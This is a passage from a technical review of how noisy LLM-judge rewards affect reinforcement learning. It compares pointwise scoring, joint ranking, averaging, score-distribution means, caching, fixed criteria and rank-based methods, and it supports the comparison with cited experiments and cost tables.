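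In one setting, the trained model scored about the same despite many more tied rewards. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, it gave all eight answers the same reward in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. Those tied groups provided no training signal, yet the model scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques. The tied groups may have contained mostly noise, or the remaining groups may have been enough.

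Steadier rewards most clearly accompanied better training when the study replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings were more repeatable in most settings and produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with the stronger judge. Chance alone would produce at least 10 wins out of 16 about 23% of the time, so the overall evidence is weak, though the result with the stronger judge is more convincing.

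Ratings also get partial credit in the repeatability measure: a change from 7 to 8 counts as 90% agreement, whereas a change from true to false counts as none. This is reasonable because the reward does move less, but a judge that used only a narrow part of the scale would also score higher. Ratings also produced fewer ties, which could explain the better training even if steadiness had no effect. Greater accuracy can't explain it, because the stronger judge's verdicts became less accurate in all four of its settings when it switched to ratings.

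When the judges checked all the criteria in a single call, agreement between repeated calls fell in 7 of 8 settings, and the trained model was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Each call covered several criteria for one answer, and the program adds up those verdicts, so a judge that is too strict lowers every part of the total. In joint ranking, a call covers several answers, and an error shared by all of them cancels when the program compares them.

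For K equally weighted criteria whose errors each have a variance of v and a correlation of r, the variance of the total reward is:

v × (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With eight criteria, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors makes the reward's variance 3.1 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether to rank answers together.

### What happens when only the noise changes?

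An ideal experiment would keep the judge's average scores fixed and change only the random error around them. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Correct Is Not Enough*, although the noise in their rewards wasn't from a judge. They trained one model to write plans for programming tasks, and a second, fixed model turned each plan into code. Half the reward came from automatic tests of the code. The other half was a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. They estimated that increase by running the second model one, three or five times with the plan and the same number of times without it.

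The trained models solved 53.75% of the test problems with one run, 54.89% with three and 53.18% with five. If noise were holding training back, five runs should have worked best, because more runs give a less noisy estimate of the same quantity. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five runs shrank the differences between plans too much, which is possible because a smaller spread gives that half of the reward less influence relative to the test results. But the four benchmarks contain about 1,230 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and chance could easily account for the order. The experiment rules out a very large benefit from less noise in this setting, but not a modest one.

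In another version, they left out the success-rate estimate and added the quality score to the test results. A scalar model produced this score, so it would be the same on every repeat. The trained model solved 51.55% of the problems, compared with 52.28% when trained on the test results alone. The difference is too small to show harm, but a steady score for good-looking plans clearly didn't bring a large improvement. Like pointwise scoring in Jia and colleagues' experiment, this score rewarded plans that led to failure.

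*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* compares four ways of scoring travel plans for groups. Direct scoring gives one overall score, a rubric combines scores for five fixed qualities, and a checklist combines yes-or-no answers. The paper's own method, DecomPR, scores how well the plan serves each traveler and combines these scores with weights fixed in advance. The table shows the variance of each method's scores across reworded versions of the same plan, averaged over groups of two, three, five and eight travelers, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. It also shows the quality of the plans that the trained models wrote.

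| Reward | Variance over rewordings | Benefit to the group | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecomPR | 0.77 | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| Rubric | 0.74 | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Direct scoring | 1.09 | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Checklist | 1.46 | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | – | 6.17 | 48.1 |

The paper presents these results as support for steadier rewards, and the least steady method, the checklist, did train the worst of the four models. But the rubric was as steady as DecomPR and led to a much smaller improvement, smaller even than direct scoring's. The benefit to the group differed far more between DecomPR and the rubric than between the rubric and the checklist, even though the checklist had about twice the rubric's variance. DecomPR also gives more weight to travelers whose needs are hard to meet and checks some facts with tools, so it favors different plans as well as scoring them more consistently.

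## Can pointwise scoring be made as steady, and at what cost?

Scoring each answer twice and averaging would probably make pointwise rewards at least as steady as a single joint ranking. If the errors of separate calls are independent, averaging k scores divides the repeat variance by k. Two calls per answer would bring the 0.026 that Jia and colleagues measured down to 0.013, below their 0.016 for joint ranking. A group of eight then needs 16 calls instead of one. (This takes both figures at face value, although they may not cover the same answers.)

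Averaging repeated calls reduces the noise from both call severity and residual error, because both change from call to call. It doesn't change the between-answer variance, so the scores become steadier without being squeezed together. If a group's signal-to-noise ratio is 1 with one call per answer, it rises to 2 with two calls and 4 with four. By the formula in the previous section, the average chance that an advantage has the correct sign rises from 75% with one call to 80% with two and 85% with four.

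Averaging repeated scores does not remove errors that the judge makes consistently. In the experiment with reworded travel plans, averaging many calls on each version would have cut the score variance from 1.10 to about 0.68 at best. Majority votes on close comparisons can also take many calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it took 11 repeats for the majority vote to match the majority of 50 trials 95% of the time.

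Averaging also makes joint rankings steadier. Two joint calls would lower 0.016 to 0.008, and pointwise scoring would then need four calls per answer, or 32 in total, to get below 0.008.

### Counting tokens as well as calls

Comparing sixteen pointwise calls with one joint call exaggerates the difference in token use, because the joint call has to read all eight answers. Suppose the instructions and question take 500 tokens, each answer takes 1,000, and the judge writes 150 tokens about each answer in either format.

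| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Repeat variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, once | 8 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 0.026 |
| Pointwise, twice | 16 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 0.013 |
| Joint ranking, once | 1 | 8,500 | 1,200 | 0.016 |
| Joint ranking, twice | 2 | 17,000 | 2,400 | 0.008 |

Scoring twice therefore costs two to three times as much as one joint ranking, even though it takes 16 calls. Caching can narrow the gap further, because many inference programs store their processing of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. If the instructions and question come first, the 16 pointwise calls need fresh processing for only 8,500 tokens, the same as the joint call. The pointwise calls still generate more output, which usually costs more per token than input. This extra output is much larger if the judge reasons at length before each score, since it may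 work through the same problem 16 times.

Pointwise calls can also run in parallel, while a joint call has to write its eight assessments one after another. With enough spare hardware, pointwise scoring may finish first.

### How much does voting help?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed DeepSeek-GRM for repeated judging. They trained it to write principles for judging the question at hand, then a critique, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Their method, which they call voting, adds up the scores from k sampled judgments. Adding also reduces ties by making the scale finer, since a single judgment has 10 possible scores per answer and the sum of eight has 73.

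The table shows the average accuracy over four sets of reward-model benchmarks, at temperature 0.5 except in the first row.

| Judgments combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, at temperature 0 | 69.9% |
| 1, sampled | 67.9% |
| 8, sampled | 70.6% |
| 32, sampled | 71.0% |

Averaging eight samples gained 2.7 points over using one, and another 24 samples added only 0.4. This is roughly what averaging should do, since eight calls remove 88% of the random variance and 32 remove 97%. But a single sample scored two points lower than a single judgment at temperature 0, so averaging eight gained only 0.7 points over that judgment, for eight times the computation.

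Filtering the judgments helped more than sampling more of them. Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar model to recognize sound critiques, and summed only the half of the judgments it rated highest. Eight samples with this filter reached 72.0%, better than 32 without it. Using only the top-rated judgment out of 32 gave 71.5%, also better than summing all 32. Some of the noise must therefore come from bad critiques rather than from small errors around a sensible score.

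In most of these tests, DeepSeek-GRM read all the answers to a question in one prompt, so voting steadied joint scores rather than pointwise ones. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the answers between samples, which averages out some order effects. The closest test of pointwise scoring used ReaLMistake, a benchmark with one response per question, where the judge has to identify which responses contain mistakes. Eight votes raised the result from 72.2 to 74.4, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

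Another judge in the comparison, CLoud, writes a critique and then produces its score through a scalar layer. Averaging eight samples raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues explain that its scores hardly varied even when its critiques changed a lot, so averaging had little variation to remove.

### Using the whole score distribution

Another remedy removes the last random step, the choice of the score token, without extra calls. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read the probability of every possible score from 1 to 9 and averaged the scores, weighted by those probabilities. In the earlier example of a judge choosing among scores from 0.5 to 0.8 at temperature 1, the reward would be 0.71 every time. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict.

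They compared this mean with the mode, the single most likely score, using four judges and several ways of presenting the answers. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, where each question has a better and a worse answer, using the mean instead of the mode raised the accuracy of pointwise scoring without a critique from 84.0% to 88.0% with GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

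These gains come almost entirely from breaking ties. They have little to do with noise, because neither the mean nor the mode involves sampling. With GPT-4o, the two answers had the same mode in 17% of pairs, each of which counted as half right, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1.

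Using the mean instead of sampling a score would reduce only the noise that arises after the critique. In the earlier example of a judge that sometimes missed a sign error, that noise was 6% of the repeat variance.

Wang and colleagues found that the distribution of scores is much narrower once the judge has written a critique. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, the standard deviation of this distribution averaged 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers generated each critique at temperature 0, so the 0.039 excludes any variation between critiques and doesn't show that writing one makes the judge steadier. The critique largely determines the score that follows, which leaves little uncertainty to average.

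*RRC* describes a more extreme case, in which a pointwise judge wrote its reasoning first and the reward was the probability of a favorable verdict. This probability was below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers and above 0.9 for 46.0%. Such a reward is nearly the same as a sampled yes or no, and it keeps all the variation that comes from the reasoning.

Dropping the critique makes pointwise scoring steady, because the mean of the scores is then the same on every call apart from rounding. It may not reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of the scores, judging without a critique was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. But their judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all old by now. The result may not hold for current reasoning models, which do much of their reasoning before the verdict.

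### Freezing one draw

Setting the temperature to 0 (rounding effects aside) and caching both make a reward repeatable by fixing one judgment, including any errors in it. That judgment may still be better than a typical sampled one. It was for DeepSeek-GRM, but Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were slightly less accurate with sampling off, so the effect seems to depend on the judge. Repeated calls at temperature 0 add almost no information, so averaging scores requires turning sampling on.

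Caching stores each score and reuses it when the same content appears again. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, did this when they trained a model to make slide presentations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the design of each slide from 0 to 1, and the program stored the score under a hash, a short code computed from the slide's content, so an identical slide always got the same score.

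Caching the scores was particularly useful in this setup because the model received a reward after every action, based on how much the quality of the whole presentation had changed. If the model edits one slide out of ten, the other nine should contribute nothing to that change. Without the cache, the judge would score them again and add nine random errors to the reward.

In ordinary training on written answers, caching helps much less. Long rollouts are almost never identical, so nearly every one needs a new call. Two answers that differ by a comma have different hashes, so they are scored separately, with as much noise between them as before. A tester who reruns the judge on fixed answers would still measure a repeat variance of zero. Caching can also make an error last longer, because the same unlucky score is reused whenever that answer recurs, instead of averaging out over new calls.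 Storing the average of several calls would reduce that risk.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also reduced the effect of the judge's noise by combining its scores with measures that give nearly the same result every time, such as whether the slides rendered properly. They assume a standard deviation of about 0.10 for each of the three parts that depend on a language model, and calculate that the total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.03. However, those three parts make up only half of the total, so real differences that only the judge can detect shrink too. After rescaling to correct for this, the noise is about 0.06, down from 0.10.

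### Fixing the criteria in advance

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained a small judge to write criteria from the question alone, then score each answer in a separate call using those criteria. A group of eight answers takes nine calls, one to write the criteria and eight to score. Sharing the criteria removes the part of call severity that comes from different calls choosing different criteria, and scoring each answer separately keeps the other answers from influencing its score.

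Before training it, they tested the idea with a large existing model, Qwen3-Max, on benchmarks with different numbers of answers per question.

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Written separately for each answer | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Written once and shared | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

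Using the same criteria for every answer, instead of writing new ones for each, added 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points on the three benchmarks. The gains are larger where more answers compete, as expected if differences between calls were part of the problem, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The gains are small, so either the choice of criteria causes little of this judge's noise, or most of the noise comes from applying them.

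Hu and colleagues selected their first training examples for unusually steady scores. Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria per question and applied each set three times to a good answer and a worse one. They kept a question only if the good answer won every comparison, then chose the set of criteria whose scores varied least. If even that set varied too much, they dropped the question. In the reinforcement learning that followed, criteria received more reward the more reliably they ranked the better answer first.

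The finished judge still benefited from averaging over several runs. Its mean accuracy on five benchmarks was 77.4% with one run, 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four. Training on steady examples evidently hadn't removed all the errors that averaging can reduce.

Breaking the judgment into small yes-or-no decisions can make pointwise rewards very repeatable. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge checked 10 fixed solutions against lists of criteria 10 times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. If that is the share of agreeing pairs, each verdict has a variance of 0.0085. The paper's larger sample had about 6.6 criteria per solution. If the criteria were weighted equally and their errors were independent, the reward would have a variance of about 0.0013, a twentieth of Jia and colleagues' pointwise figure. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3,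 the variance would be about 0.0035. But the test covered only 10 solutions, and the two studies used different tasks and judges.

Stronger judges still sometimes give the same answer different scores. In *RAR^2* (2026), three judges each graded 100 fixed answers to professional questions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total every time for 76 of them. The standard deviation of its repeated scores averaged 1.45 percentage points over all 100 answers, and about 6 points over the 24 whose totals changed. Across the three judges, the average over all 100 answers ranged from 1.45 to 5.42 points. A swing of 6 points could easily reorder rollouts of similar quality.

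Checklists also produce many ties. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote the criteria and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them. Its average accuracy was 71.3% when the judge saw both answers and 42.1% when it scored them separately. The second figure is so low that ties probably counted as mistakes.

The Rubric-ARROW judge replaces each yes-or-no verdict with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". A criterion with a 60% probability of "true" and a 40% probability of "false" contributes +0.2 on each call, instead of a yes on some calls and a no on others. Like the mean score, this removes only the randomness from sampling the final verdict. Scores can still vary if the criteria or any reasoning before the verdict changes between calls.

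Jiang and colleagues also prove a result about averaging, which they use while training the judge. They compare each score for one answer with the average of n scores for the other answer. If the true gap is Δ and each score has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ, the better answer comes out ahead with probability:

Φ(Δ ÷ (σ × √(1 + 1/n)))

When two answers' expected scores differ by one standard deviation of the scoring noise, comparing a single score for one answer with the average of n scores for the other ranks them correctly 76% of the time for n = 1 and 81% for n = 4. Increasing n can never raise this above 84%, because one answer still has only a single noisy score. Averaging four scores for both answers would give 92%. The 84% limit applies to training the judge. A developer who later uses the judge for rewards can average several scores for every answer.

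### Turning scores into ranks

Some methods keep the separate scores and change only how they become advantages. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in a group and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. This requires no extra calls, and the answers never share a context.

GOPO reached higher rewards than GRPO throughout training in experiments on summarization and chat, which used Qwen3 models of three sizes and a scalar reward model. On summarization, the largest model trained with GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward after 100 steps. A judge preferred that early version to the final GRPO model 52% of the time, so the two were about equally good.

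Since the rewards came from a scalar model, this isn't evidence of a steadier judge. Like other sorted scores, GOPO's ranks limit the effect of outliers but preserve any mistakes in the order. Choi and colleagues' own analysis finds that GOPO makes the updates noisier. The variance of the gradient noise is higher than under GRPO by a factor of:

4(G + 1) ÷ (3(G − 1))

For a group of eight, that is 1.7. The increase comes from the wider range of the advantages, which also strengthens the useful signal and makes the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point relatively weaker. Some of GOPO's faster progress may come from this and not from ranking.

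Niu and colleagues tried both sorted scores and a dedicated ranker in their method, RLRR. The ranker did much better in their writing experiment, described earlier. It reads several answers together and predicts their order through a classification layer, without writing a critique, so sampling can't change the order it predicts for a given list. For most of its training examples, the correct order came from a scalar reward model's scores. A stronger language model supplied the order where those scores put wrong answers above right ones.

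The ranker handles a fixed number of answers at a time, so larger groups have to be split. The program then rates the top answers of two subgroups equally unless something else separates them. On mathematics and logic problems, the program also ranks correct answers above wrong ones and shorter correct answers above longer ones. RLRR outperformed GRPO and similar methods on these problems and produced the shortest answers, but the preference for shorter correct answers could by itself explain why its answers were shortest.

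*RRC* ranks answers by comparing them two at a time. In one version, the judge compares every pair in the group, and each win earns a fixed reward. In the other, it compares each answer with a set of anchors, which are answers from a fixed reference model. In both versions, the judge can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict.

Anchors are meant to reduce the number of judge calls, and they do when groups are large and anchors are few. But the main experiments used eight answers and eight anchors, which required 64 comparisons per group, compared with 28 for all pairs. More comparisons did not mean longer training, which took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours with all pairs. Using eight votes per comparison added only 1.2 hours with anchors and 2.0 hours with all pairs, because eight GPUs ran the judge in parallel while training continued.

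*RRC* also includes a rare comparison of repeated scoring and ranking with the same number of judge calls. The baseline compares each answer with a single reference answer and uses the judge's preference as the reward. The table shows how often a final evaluator preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reference answer, single call | 31.4% |
| One reference answer, majority of repeated calls | 32.8% |
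| One reference answer, average probability over repeated calls | 30.1% |
| Ranking from all pairs | 36.4% |
| Ranking from anchors | 35.8% |

Repeated calls barely helped, while ranking gained 4 to 5 points over the single call. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance. Ranking's advantage is more convincing because it also appears on three other benchmarks.

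But if five of eight answers clearly beat the baseline's reference, averaging repeated judgments still gives them all nearly the same reward. Comparing each answer with the other seven, or with eight anchors of varying quality, can separate them. The experiment therefore supports using judge calls for different comparisons rather than repeating the same one, but it doesn't test averaged pointwise scores.

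### The options side by side

The call counts below are for a group of eight.

| Method | Calls | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ranking, once | 1 | Differences in severity between calls | Other random errors, order effects, influence of the other answers |
| Averaging k separate scores | 8k | All but 1/k of the random variance | Consistent errors |
| DeepSeek-GRM voting with k samples | k with a shared prompt, 8k without | All but 1/k of the random variance, and some order effects | Consistent errors |
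| Mean of the score distribution | 8 | Random choice of the score token | Variation from a sampled critique |
| Temperature 0 | 8 | Most variation on identical text | Any error in the frozen judgment |
| Caching | 8 or fewer | All variation on identical text | Any error in the stored score, noise between similar answers |
| CE-RM | 9 | Differences in criteria between calls | Errors in applying the criteria, poor criteria that affect the whole group |
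| Rubric-ARROW | 9 | Differences in criteria, random choice of each verdict | Variation from the criteria and any earlier reasoning |
| GOPO | 8 | Influence of extreme scores | Answers in the wrong order |
| RLRR with its ranker | 8 ÷ answers per call | Sampling noise, differences in severity within a subgroup | Consistent errors, missing comparisons between subgroups |
| RRC with all pairs | 28, or 224 with eight votes | Differences in severity within each pair, and some random errors with voting | Consistent preferences, such as for a certain style |
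| RRC with eight anchors | 64, or 512 with eight votes | Differences in severity between answer and anchor, and some random errors with voting | Consistent preferences, ties among answers that beat every anchor |
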